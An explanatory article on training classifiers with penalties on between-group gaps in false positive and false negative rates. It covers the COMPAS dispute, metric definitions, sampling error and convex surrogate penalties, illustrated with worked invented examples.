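# Penalising differences in false positive and false negative rates between protected groups during training

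## What does it mean to penalise a difference in error rates between groups?

Penalising a difference in error rates is a way of training a classifier to make mistakes at similar rates for two groups of people. A classifier is a rule that uses recorded features to predict which of two classes a case belongs to, such as whether a loan applicant will default or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Ordinary training looks for the rule with the smallest total of mistakes, which may be weighted by how serious they are. Penalised training adds to that total a penalty that grows as the groups' error rates move apart, and looks for the rule that keeps the sum small.

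Most classifiers compute a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance that a case is positive, and make a positive decision if the score is above a threshold and a negative one if it is below. A positive label can be good news (will repay) or bad news (will reoffend). Training adjusts the parameters behind the score, written θ, on past cases whose true labels are known, so as to reduce a loss, which measures how far the classifier's outputs are from those labels. The simplest loss is the share of wrong decisions. In practice engineers mostly use a smoother one, such as cross-entropy, which penalises a confident mistake more than an uncertain one. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the standard result that, if the score is the true probability, the best threshold is one half when both kinds of mistake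 are equally bad and higher when false positives are worse.

The two kinds of mistake need separate rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people whose true label is negative whom the classifier labels positive. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people whose true label is positive whom it labels negative. Each can be computed within a group, and the groups come from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or common morality forbids discrimination. Take an invented classifier and two groups of 1,000 people:

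| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People whose true label is negative | 600 | 400 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged as positive | 90 | 120 |
| FPR | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| People whose true label is positive | 400 | 600 |
| Of these, missed | 120 | 90 |
| FNR | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 79% |

The classifier makes 210 mistakes in each group, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would find nothing wrong. But people who belong in the negative class are twice as likely to be misclassified if they are in group 1, and people who belong in the positive class are twice as likely to be misclassified if they are in group 0. The error-rate gap, the absolute difference between the two groups' rates, is 0.15 for both the FPR and the FNR.

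Error rates can differ between groups without anyone intending it. The groups here have different base rates, meaning different shares of people whose true label is positive (40% in group 0 and 60% in group 1). Scores tend to run higher in the group with the higher base rate, even for people whose true label is negative, so a common threshold wrongly classifies a larger share of them as positive. According to *Classification*, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates when base rates differ.

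Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not reliably help either. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes this to redundant encodings, meaning that other features together predict the attribute well enough to stand in for it.

### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the interest in error-rate gaps goes back to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. Developed by the company Northpointe, it scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and none of its 137 questions was about race. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white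 defendants who did not reoffend. It had given a low rating to 47.7% of the white defendants who did reoffend, compared with 28.0% of the Black defendants who did.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 defendants, treating any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Accuracy calculated from these counts is about 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. Much as in the invented example, overall accuracy is similar, but one group has a higher false positive rate and the other a higher false negative rate.

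Northpointe replied that its scores predicted equally well for both groups. *Response to ProPublica*, a statement from equivant, which now sells Northpointe's products, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica's own table gives Northpointe's defence some support. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could give a "higher risk" label roughly the same weight for either group.

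Northpointe also objected to the cut-off, arguing that grouping medium scores with high ones inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica had the stronger argument on this point. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that counting only the high scores made the disparity worse. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to carry the label.

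The main disagreement was about which people to count. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people flagged had reoffended. Both calculations depend on how many people were wrongly flagged, but they divide by different totals, and both can be done correctly on the same records. In the invented example, 280 of the 370 people flagged in group 0 are truly positive (76%), as are 510 of the 630 flagged in group 1 (81%), so a defender of that classifier could make almost the same argument as Northpointe. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot equalise both kinds of measure except in degenerate cases, which is why the dispute over whether equal error rates are the right aim has continued beyond the one over COMPAS.

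### Four names for three conditions

Hardt and colleagues gave the usual formal statement of ProPublica's side of the argument. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if its decision is statistically independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true label. With two classes, this means equal FPRs and equal FNRs across groups.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, arrived at the same idea independently and called its violation disparate mistreatment. Their term also covers differences in overall error rate and in error rates among people who received the same decision, but the two notions are the same for FPR and FNR.

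Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal FNRs. Hardt and colleagues had cases like lending in mind, where people want to be in the positive class and those who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The condition needs care where "positive" means "dangerous". Applied to COMPAS, it would equalise the share of reoffenders the tool misses but leave wrongful "higher risk" labels as unequal as before. Zafar and colleagues suggest that loan approval might call for equal FNRs, while pretrial decisions might call for equal FPRs alone because jailing an innocent person is considered worse than releasing a guilty one.

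Demographic parity requires that groups receive positive decisions at equal rates, regardless of the true labels. The invented classifier fails this test, since it flags 37% of group 0 and 63% of group 1. A perfect classifier would also fail, flagging 40% and 60%, which is one of two objections that Hardt and colleagues raise. The other is that a lender could pass by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Equalised odds always permits a perfect classifier, whose error rates are zero in every group.

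### The penalised objective

None of these conditions says how to obtain a classifier that meets it. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, proposed to build the condition into training by minimising

loss(θ) + λ₁ · |FPR₀(θ) − FPR₁(θ)| + λ₂ · |FNR₀(θ) − FNR₁(θ)|

where the subscripts on the rates mark the groups. In words: the ordinary loss, plus λ₁ times the gap in false positive rates, plus λ₂ times the gap in false negative rates. The penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers of zero or more that somebody has to choose before training. They work as prices. At λ₁ = 0.1, a gap of ten percentage points in the FPR counts as much as one extra percentage point of error. With both weights at zero the formula is ordinary training again, and with only λ₂ above zero it pursues equal opportunity.

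Some papers, such as *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), write the second gap in true positive rates instead of FNRs. The absolute difference is the same, because the true positive rate is one minus the FNR. The two gaps can also be combined in ways other than adding them.

Suppose the loss is the share of wrong decisions. The classifier in the table has an error of 0.21 and two gaps of 0.15, so with both weights at 1 its objective is 0.21 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.51. Suppose training could also reach a second classifier, with an FPR and an FNR of 0.23 in both groups. Its error is 0.23 and its gaps are zero, so its objective is 0.23 whatever the weights. If the two weights are equal, the second classifier has the lower objective once they exceed about 0.07, and choosing it reduces accuracy from 79% to 77%.

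In this exchange, wrongful flags fall from 120 to 92 in group 1 but rise from 90 to 138 in group 0. Missed positives fall from 120 to 92 in group 0 but rise from 90 to 138 in group 1. The penalty depends only on the gap between the groups' rates, so it shrinks whether the higher rate falls or the lower rate rises. Only the loss term keeps overall error down. Without it, a classifier that flagged everybody would be ideal, because its FPR would be 1 and its FNR 0 in both groups. Even with the loss term included, at penalty weights of 1, that useless rule scores slightly better than the classifier in the table, despite an error of 0.50.

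### How it differs from an ordinary regulariser

In machine learning, a regulariser is any term added to the loss to steer training towards a preferred kind of solution. The most common one is the sum of the squared parameters, which favours small parameter values and makes the classifier less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. This term depends only on the parameters θ, so computing it requires no data.

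The error-rate penalty has the same place in the formula, but Bechavod and Ligett point out that it depends on the data as well as the classifier, and that it operates on groups, while the usual loss is a sum over individuals. Computing it requires cases, their true labels and each person's group. Their approach was partly inspired by a 2011 paper in which Kamishima, Akaho and Sakuma penalised the statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, a goal closer to demographic parity.

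Because the penalty depends on group error rates, an extra mistake can lower the training objective. If the classifier in the table wrongly flags one more person in group 0, the overall error rises by 1/2,000, but group 0's FPR rises by 1/600, which narrows the gap with group 1 by the same amount. The objective therefore falls if λ₁ is above 0.3. The same mistake in group 1 would widen the gap and raise the objective by more than in ordinary training. No ordinary loss or regulariser makes the effect of an error depend on the person's group and on both groups' error rates.

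FPR and FNR are calculated by counting yes-or-no decisions, so they stay constant under most small changes in θ and jump when a decision changes. Gradient-based training therefore needs a smooth substitute for them.

### Before, during and after training

The penalty is one of several remedies, which researchers classify by when they act. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, uses the common names pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Before training, an engineer can reweight or resample the data, or transform the features so that they carry less information about the protected attribute. After training, an engineer can change the classifier's decisions without changing the classifier itself. Hardt and colleagues do this by keeping the finished score and setting thresholds by group, with some randomisation where no pair of thresholds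 equalises both error rates.

The penalty is applied during training and increases the loss as the gap in error rates grows, without fixing the gap's size in advance. Zafar and colleagues used a closely related method, constrained training, which minimises the loss while keeping the gap within a fixed limit. *Classification* explains that methods applied during training can reach the best combination of accuracy and fairness because they optimise for both from the start. However, they need access to the raw data and the training process, and are usually tied to particular kinds of model. Post-processing works on any finished classifier, including one bought from a vendor, but it openly applies different thresholds to different groups.

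Developers use all three. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found in-processing in 44.8% of a sample of GitHub projects and pre-processing in 37.9%. Constraints were the most common in-processing method.

Researchers have also kept changing the penalty since 2017, mostly to handle more than two groups. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) gives each group its own penalty weight. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) targets the worst deviations among subgroups defined by age, sex or race, because training with cross-entropy alone can leave large gaps even when average performance is strong. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) addresses subgroups defined by several protected characteristics at once. These may contain so few positive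 cases that a measured gap could be due to chance, so the method penalises a statistic that reflects how strong the evidence for a gap is, rather than the raw difference.

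## How is the difference measured?

Measurement starts from a single probability: the chance that the classifier makes a positive decision about a person, given the person's true label and group. For each true label y, the L1 gap is the absolute difference in that probability between two groups:

gap(y) = |P(prediction = 1 | true label = y, group = 0) − P(prediction = 1 | true label = y, group = 1)|

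When y = 0, the two probabilities are FPRs, so the formula gives the FPR gap. When y = 1, they are true positive rates, whose gap equals the FNR gap. The invented classifier has FPRs of 0.15 and 0.30 and FNRs of 0.30 and 0.15, so its gap is 0.15 for both labels.

The name comes from the L1 distance, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. It adds up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible outcome. Among people whose true label is negative, the invented classifier flags 15% of group 0 and clears 85%, while in group 1 it flags 30% and clears 70%. The L1 distance is |0.15 − 0.30| + |0.85 − 0.70| = 0.30, which is twice the difference in rates. The factor of two always appears for a yes-or-no decision, because a higher flag rate lowers the clearance rate by the same amount. Researchers usually drop it, which only changes the scale of the penalty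 weight.

### Combining the two gaps

A classifier has one gap for each true label, but many papers report a single number. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) adds the FPR gap to the FNR gap. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness, has a metric named "equalized odds difference". By default it is the larger of the two gaps, but users can choose the mean instead.

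IBM's toolkit AIF360 offers two averages with similar names. Its "average odds error" is the mean of the two absolute gaps. Its "average odds difference" is the mean of the signed differences in FPR and true positive rate, so differences with opposite signs can cancel. The table applies all four measures to the invented classifier and to two variations on it. The FNRs are equal in the first variation, and in the second, group 1 has the higher rate of both errors, 0.30 against 0.15.

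| Measure | Invented classifier | Equal FNRs | Group 1 worse on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute gaps | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Larger absolute gap | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean of absolute gaps | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Mean of signed differences | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 |

In the last column, the classifier makes both kinds of mistake twice as often for group 1, yet the signed average is zero. AIF360's documentation states that zero indicates equality of odds. In April 2024 a user objected on AIF360's GitHub page that the toolkit wrongly presents this measure as a relaxation of equalised odds, and the arithmetic supports the objection. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) has the same flaw in a formula that defines "equalized odds" as the signed sum. *FairBalance* (2021) avoids the problem by pairing the signed average with the difference in true positive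 rates. If both are zero, the false positive rates must be equal too.

"EOD" means equalised odds difference in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* by Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) but equal opportunity difference in *FairBalance*. The term "equal opportunity" can also refer to the gap in either error rate. Madras and colleagues treat the negative class as the desirable one, so their equal opportunity distance is the FPR gap. Readers therefore need to check the formulas before comparing EOD values from different papers.

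The sum and the mean always rank classifiers in the same order, since one is half the other. The larger gap can rank them differently because it doesn't change when the smaller gap closes, as the first two columns show. With an average, a small gap in one error rate can offset a large gap in the other. A commenter in a Fairlearn discussion on GitHub raised a similar worry about averaging and advised people to compute the FPR and FNR separately, which is the better practice for an audit. A training objective needs one number, but its two penalty weights already let the developer decide how much each gap counts.

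### Absolute, squared and ratio measures

Squaring the gaps penalises one large gap more than two moderate gaps with the same sum. Gaps of 0.15 and 0.15 have the same absolute sum as gaps of 0.30 and 0, but their squares sum to 0.045 rather than 0.09. Squaring also makes the same reduction count for less as a gap closes. Reducing a gap from 0.30 to 0.29 lowers the square by 0.0059, while reducing it from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the square by only 0.0003. An absolute penalty falls by the same amount in both cases. Bechavod and Ligett tried absolute and squared versions of their trainable penalty, and gave a practical reason for squaring, which is that the absolute value, unlike the square, has no defined slope at zero.

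A ratio measures the disparity relative to the size of the rates. FPRs of 0.01 and 0.03 differ by two percentage points, as do FPRs of 0.41 and 0.43, but in the first case one group faces three times the risk of the other. Some researchers prefer ratios for this reason, and *Debiasing classifiers* (2020) uses them for its comparison. But a ratio depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. In the invented example, the FNRs have a ratio of 0.15/0.30 = 0.50, while the true positive rates have a ratio of 0.70/0.85 = 0.82. The difference is 0.15 either way. Fairlearn's "equalized odds ratio" divides the smallest group's rate by the largest for both the true positive rate and the FPR, and reports the lower result. For the invented classifier, that is 0.50, from the FPR. If only the FNRs had differed, it would have returned 0.82, even though one group's deserving members would still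 have been twice as likely to miss out.

### The effect of the threshold

FPR and FNR belong to a classifier with a particular threshold. If the threshold moves, both rates change in both groups, and so do the gaps. Suppose the invented classifier's scores produced these FPRs:

| Threshold | FPR, group 0 | FPR, group 1 | Difference | Ratio (larger to smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
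| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 3.0 |

As the threshold rises, the difference (fourth column) shrinks and the ratio (fifth column) grows, so whether a stricter threshold appears fairer depends on which measure is used.

The COMPAS dispute involved a choice of this kind. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the ratio between the two groups' FPRs rose from 1.9 to three. But a stricter cut-off lowers both rates, so the difference between them did not necessarily grow. It was 21.4 percentage points at the original cut-off, and with a ratio of three it would have been larger only if the FPR for Black defendants had stayed above about 32%.

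A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the FPR at every threshold, with one curve for each group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that these curves can be used to examine equalised odds group by group. Each group's threshold sets its operating point on its curve, and a classifier satisfies equalised odds when the groups' points coincide. Two groups with identical curves can still have unequal error rates if a common threshold puts them at different points along the curve.

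Comparing whole ROC curves cannot replace comparing error rates. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between groups in AUC, the area under the ROC curve, as its main measure of disparity because AUC does not depend on one threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Raising every score in group 1 by the same amount would leave that group's AUC unchanged, but more of its healthy patients would cross the threshold and be wrongly diagnosed.

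### More than two groups

With three or more groups, the analyst must choose how to summarise the spread of their FPRs. One approach is to compare all pairs. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2025) uses the largest gap over every pair of groups and every class. With two classes, this equals Fairlearn's default, which subtracts the smallest rate from the largest for each type of error and takes the larger of the two differences. The R package yardstick also reports the maximum pairwise disparity.

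*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) collects the summaries used in papers and software. These also include the largest distance of any group from the mean, the average distance from the mean, and ratios. The paper adds the variance. The next table applies some of these summaries to three invented classifiers, each with four groups and a mean FPR of 0.20.

| FPRs of the four groups | Largest minus smallest | Average over all pairs | Largest distance from mean | Average distance from mean | Variance |
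|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.010 |

The difference between the largest and smallest rates is the easiest measure to explain, but it ignores every group in between and is the same for all of these classifiers. The largest distance from the mean is highest for the third classifier, where one group does much worse than the rest. The variance is highest for the second, where the population splits into two parts with different error rates.

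Some measures compare each group's rate with the pooled rate across everybody instead of with the unweighted mean of the group rates. Larger groups count for more in the pooled rate, so it is close to the largest group's rate. If 90% of the people whose actual label is negative belong to a group with an FPR of 0.10 and the rest to a group with an FPR of 0.30, the pooled FPR is 0.12. The majority's FPR differs from this by 0.02 and the minority's by 0.18.

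Franco and colleagues group patients into three bands of skin type or age and use variance in their training penalty. Within each true class, they average the predicted probabilities of each group, take the variance of those averages, and add the results for the two classes. With two groups, the variance is a fraction of the squared gap between their averages, so these penalties are small. If the averages of two groups differed by 0.15 in both classes, the penalty would add at most 0.011 to the loss at the weight of 0.5 that Franco and colleagues chose, while a penalty on the sum of absolute gaps would add 0.15 at the same weight. Penalty weights from different papers are therefore comparable only if the penalties have the same formula.

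### Counted decisions and average probabilities

Most of these examples use hard rates, which count decisions. Franco and colleagues' penalty uses soft rates, which average the predicted probabilities without applying a threshold. The soft FPR of a group is the average predicted probability among its members whose true label is negative. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* computes its training penalty the same way, on each small batch of data. Soft rates are convenient for training because they change smoothly with the classifier's parameters, but people are affected by the classifier's decisions, which the hard rates measure.

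The soft gap can be zero when the hard gap is large, and vice versa. Suppose every actual negative in group 0 has a score of 0.40, while in group 1 half of the actual negatives score 0.20 and half score 0.60. The average is 0.40 in both groups, so the soft gap is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the classifier flags none of the actual negatives in group 0 and half of those in group 1, so the hard gap is 0.50. If instead all the actual negatives score 0.10 in one group and 0.45 in the other, the soft gap is 0.35 and the hard gap is zero.

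Soft rates have an exact meaning if each score is treated as the probability of a positive decision, as Madras and colleagues do. A person with a score of 0.40 would then have a 40% chance of being flagged, and the soft FPR would be the expected share of people flagged among those whose true label is negative. Few lenders or hospitals would want to randomise their decisions, so a paper that trains on soft rates should still report hard ones.

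Madras and colleagues also arrive at the L1 gap by a different method. They train a neural network to turn each person's features into a representation, a list of numbers that other people can later use to build classifiers. A second network, the adversary, receives the representation and the true label and predicts the person's group. The first network is trained to make those predictions fail.

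To score the adversary for equalised odds, they sort people into four cells by group and true label. In each cell they average the absolute difference between the adversary's guess and the actual group, coded 0 or 1, then subtract the sum of the four averages from 2. Suppose an adversary knew only the true label and the invented classifier's decision, and guessed group 1 for everyone the classifier flagged and group 0 for everyone else. Among people whose true label is negative, it would misidentify 15% of group 0 and 70% of group 1. Among people whose true label is positive, it would misidentify 70% of group 0 and 15% of group 1. Its score would be 2 − 1.70 = 0.30, which equals the sum of the FPR and FNR gaps.

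Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's score is at least the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates for any classifier built on the representation. They note that if the adversary is given only the decisions and true labels, training against the best adversary is equivalent to adding the gaps to the loss, much as Bechavod and Ligett do. An adversary given the whole representation can score higher, which gives a stricter guarantee.

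Averaging within each cell makes the loss "group-normalised", so an adversary that always guesses the larger group scores zero, even if that group makes up 95% of the data. Earlier work trained adversaries with cross-entropy over all examples, and Madras and colleagues constructed an unbalanced data set on which that loss misleads the adversary. In their experiments on Adult, a set of US census records, the adversarial loss designed for a given fairness measure tended to give the best accuracy when that measure was low. The advantage was uneven elsewhere, which they attribute to unstable adversarial training. They also note that L1 losses can be hard to optimise with gradients.

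### Sampling error

Every measured rate is an estimate from a limited number of people. Suppose a classifier's true FPR is 0.20 in both of two groups, and an auditor tests it on 100 true negatives from each. The standard error of each measured rate is the square root of 0.20 × 0.80 / 100, which is 0.04. The difference between two independent rates has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.057. This difference averages zero over many audits, but its absolute value averages more than zero because chance differences in either direction count as positive gaps. For a roughly normal quantity centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. The auditor would therefore measure an average gap of about 0.045 even though the true rates are equal, and would find a gap of 0.10 or more in about 9% of such audits.

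Halving the gap expected from chance alone takes four times as many people, counting only those with the relevant true label. If each group has only ten people whose true label is negative, which can easily happen in a small training batch, the expected gap in false positive rates from chance alone is about 0.14.

The gap expected from chance alone also depends on the measure. If the auditor tests 100 true positives per group as well, and the true FNR is 0.20 in both, the expected sum of the FPR and FNR gaps is 0.09, and the expected value of the larger gap is 0.064. The gap also grows with the number of groups. With 100 true negatives in each, the expected difference between the largest and smallest FPR rises to about 0.09 for five groups and 0.12 for ten, even though the true FPR is the same in every group.

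Lum and colleagues prove this upward bias for several of the summaries in their collection and confirm it for all of them in simulations that divide about 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 groups. A classifier can therefore look more unfair by language than by age simply because there are more languages than age groups. They also derive a correction for the variance. The measured variance exceeds the true variance, on average, by the mean of the squared standard errors of the group rates, so an analyst can subtract an estimate of that amount.

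The usual way to account for sampling error is to report a confidence interval, often from a bootstrap, which redraws the test data many times with replacement and records how the measure varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that Fairlearn supports such intervals. But the ordinary bootstrap fails badly for summaries over many small groups. In simulations with 100 equally treated groups, Lum and colleagues found that the nominal 95% intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero. Subtracting the sampling error once did not help, because redrawing the data adds noise of its own. After they corrected for both sources of noise, the intervals contained the true value in 99% of runs when groups were equal and in 93% to 95% when they were not.

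Lum and colleagues applied the correction to a classifier trained on Adult, a real dataset, and measured how much its true positive rate varied by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity on both, while the corrected ones included zero. This does not establish equal treatment, because there were too few data to settle the question either way. The smallest racial group was 0.9% of the test set, or about 130 people, and the true positive rate depends only on those among them who earned more than $50,000.

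*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) reports the same problem in a model that predicts occupations. With the smallest training sample, the model labelled only 41 people in the test set as surgeons, and the gender gap in true positive rates was unstable. The paper recommends using the gap in positive decisions instead for small samples, because it varied less. But that gap measures demographic parity, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether qualified women and men are equally likely to be recognised.

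For two groups, the most useful interval is for the signed difference in each error rate, and it can span zero. In the invented example, the FPRs are calculated from 600 and 400 actual negatives, so the difference of 0.15 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.20. With a tenth as many people and the same rates, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.32, and the auditor could not rule out equal rates or a gap twice as large as measured. A report should give this interval for each error alongside each group's rates, its numbers of actual negatives and positives, and the threshold. It should also use data held back from training, because a penalty can shrink the gap more on the training data than on new people.

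Confidence intervals matter most for small groups. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for every group's measures and prints the full set for its smallest group, 42 people of unknown gender. Even if all 42 were actual negatives, a measured FPR of 0.20 would be compatible with a true FPR anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.32.

These intervals apply to a single trained classifier. Retraining from a different random starting point or on a different split of the data can also change the gap, and researchers often report only this variation. Franco and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and they warn that the spread across seeds is not a confidence interval and does not show that one method beats another. Showing that a penalty reduces the gap requires enough people in the test set to measure the gap and enough training runs to show that the reduction was not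 due to chance.

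## How is the difference turned into something training can reduce?

Most classifiers learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters θ a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of the objective's slopes, one for each parameter. An error-rate gap gives no such direction because it changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, whether the gap is 0.15 or 0.90.

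Searching for the best classifier without gradients is impractical. Bechavod and Ligett cite a 2017 result by Woodworth and colleagues that matching both error rates takes exponential time in the worst case, even for linear classifiers. Researchers therefore replace each yes-or-no decision with a surrogate, a function that changes gradually with the score.

Many surrogates fit one formula, which Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) set out in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*. Let t be a person's score minus the threshold, so that the decision is positive when t is above zero. The true rate of positive decisions is the average of a step function that equals 1 when t is above zero and 0 otherwise. The surrogate rate is the average of some other function, φ(t), over the same people. Yao and colleagues apply this to demographic parity. Averaging only over people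 with the same true label y gives the version for error rates:

surrogate gap(y) = |average of φ(t) in group 0 with label y − average of φ(t) in group 1 with label y|

### Average scores instead of error rates

Bechavod and Ligett made the simplest choice, φ(t) = t, so they compare average scores. Their classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature by a parameter, adds the results to get a score, θ·x, and makes a positive decision if the score is above zero. The equation θ·x = 0 describes a flat boundary between the two decisions. A person's score is proportional to their distance from this boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other.

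To penalise the FPR gap, they take the people whose true label is negative, average their scores within each group, and subtract. Averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the features first and then applying θ, so the difference simplifies to

average of θ·x in group 0 − average of θ·x in group 1 = θ·x̄

where x̄ is the average feature list of group 0's true negatives minus that of group 1's. The penalty is either the absolute value |θ·x̄| or the square (θ·x̄)². The FNR penalty has the same form, with a second x̄ computed from the people whose true label is positive. Neither x̄ depends on θ, so the computer can work out both before training starts.

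Suppose a court's classifier uses two features, the number of prior arrests and whether the defendant is under 25 (coded 1 or 0). Among defendants who did not reoffend, group 0 averages one prior arrest and group 1 averages three, while 20% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 are under 25. Subtracting group 1's averages from group 0's gives x̄ = (−2, −0.1). If the classifier's parameters are 0.4 for arrests and 1.0 for age, θ·x̄ = −0.8 − 0.1 = −0.9, so the absolute penalty is 0.9 and the squared penalty is 0.81.

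The gradients are short:

- absolute penalty: x̄ if θ·x̄ is positive, −x̄ if it is negative
- squared penalty: 2(θ·x̄)x̄

In the example these are (2, 0.1) and (3.6, 0.18). Both penalties therefore reduce the parameter for arrests twenty times as fast as the parameter for age, because the groups' non-reoffenders differ twenty times as much on arrests as on age. The ordinary loss counteracts this to the extent that arrests help predict reoffending.

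Most linear classifiers have an intercept, a constant that they add to every score. Raising it changes who gets a positive decision but does not affect the penalty, because it cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Bechavod and Ligett also include the protected attribute among the features, and its parameter does affect the penalty. The attribute's entry in x̄ is always −1, so a parameter of −0.9 would bring the penalty in the example to zero by deducting 0.9 from every score in group 1. This is equivalent to giving group 1 a higher threshold. A single deduction usually cannot bring both penalties to zero, because the average scores of the groups' true positives will generally differ by some other amount.

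Bechavod and Ligett apply the penalties to logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts the score into a probability. Training minimises

−log-likelihood(θ) + c₁·R_FP(θ) + c₂·R_FN(θ) + q·‖θ‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, R_FP and R_FN are the two penalties, and the last term is the ordinary regulariser, the sum of the squared parameters. The expression is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also its lowest point overall, so training can't get stuck in a worse one. The logistic regression loss is convex, and so is the absolute value or square of any function linear in θ, such as θ·x̄. Adding convex functions with weights of zero or more gives another convex function.

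The true FPR gap has none of these properties. The argument extends to support vector machines with kernels, whose boundary is flat in a transformed feature space, but not to neural networks, whose score is not a linear function of the parameters.

Bechavod and Ligett started from a stricter requirement, that θ·x̄ equal exactly zero for both kinds of error. They relaxed it into a penalty because a classifier with a small remaining gap can be much better overall, and because driving a stand-in for the gap to zero may only overfit the training data. They also wanted to see the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The penalty uses the absolute value or the square so that it penalises differences in both directions. Otherwise, training could keep lowering the objective by pushing group 0's scores further below group 1's.

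The 2011 penalty by Kamishima and colleagues, which inspired them, used mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the protected attribute. If the prediction is the yes-or-no decision, the mutual information in the invented example is about 0.05 bits, because the classifier flags 37% of one group and 63% of the other. Even a perfect classifier would get a penalty of about 0.03 bits, because the groups' base rates differ.

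Kamishima's penalty is also not convex, as Goel, Yaghini and Faltings (2018) note in *Non-Discriminatory Machine Learning through Convex Fairness Criteria*. They keep their own problem convex by leaving differences between groups out of it. Their method maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of people's chances of a favourable decision, with weights that depend on how often each group had unfavourable outcomes in the past. They designed it for demographic parity but suggest it could be extended to error rates.

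### Choosing the weight by the true gap

The weights c₁ and c₂ are not the prices λ₁ and λ₂ from the original objective. They multiply differences in average score, which have no fixed relation to percentage points of error. In a demonstration with 5,000 simulated people, Bechavod and Ligett tried weights as high as 600. Their training scheme therefore uses the surrogate to produce candidate classifiers and the true gaps to choose among them:

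1. Split the data at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose a grid of weights c, starting at zero. For each one, select q by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the classifier to part of the training set and checks it on the rest.
3. Minimise the convex objective for each pair of c and q.
4. For each resulting classifier, calculate the share of wrong decisions plus the true FPR and FNR gaps on the training set, and keep the classifier with the lowest total.
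5. Measure that classifier's accuracy and gaps on the test set.

They averaged the results of five random splits. In step 4, each true gap has a weight of zero or one, depending on whether the aim is to equalise FPRs, FNRs or both. An invented grid shows how the choice works when both weights are one:

| Weight c | Sum of average-score gaps | Wrong decisions | FPR gap | FNR gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
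| 0 | 1.70 | 0.210 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.510 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.216 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.366 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.275 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.290 |

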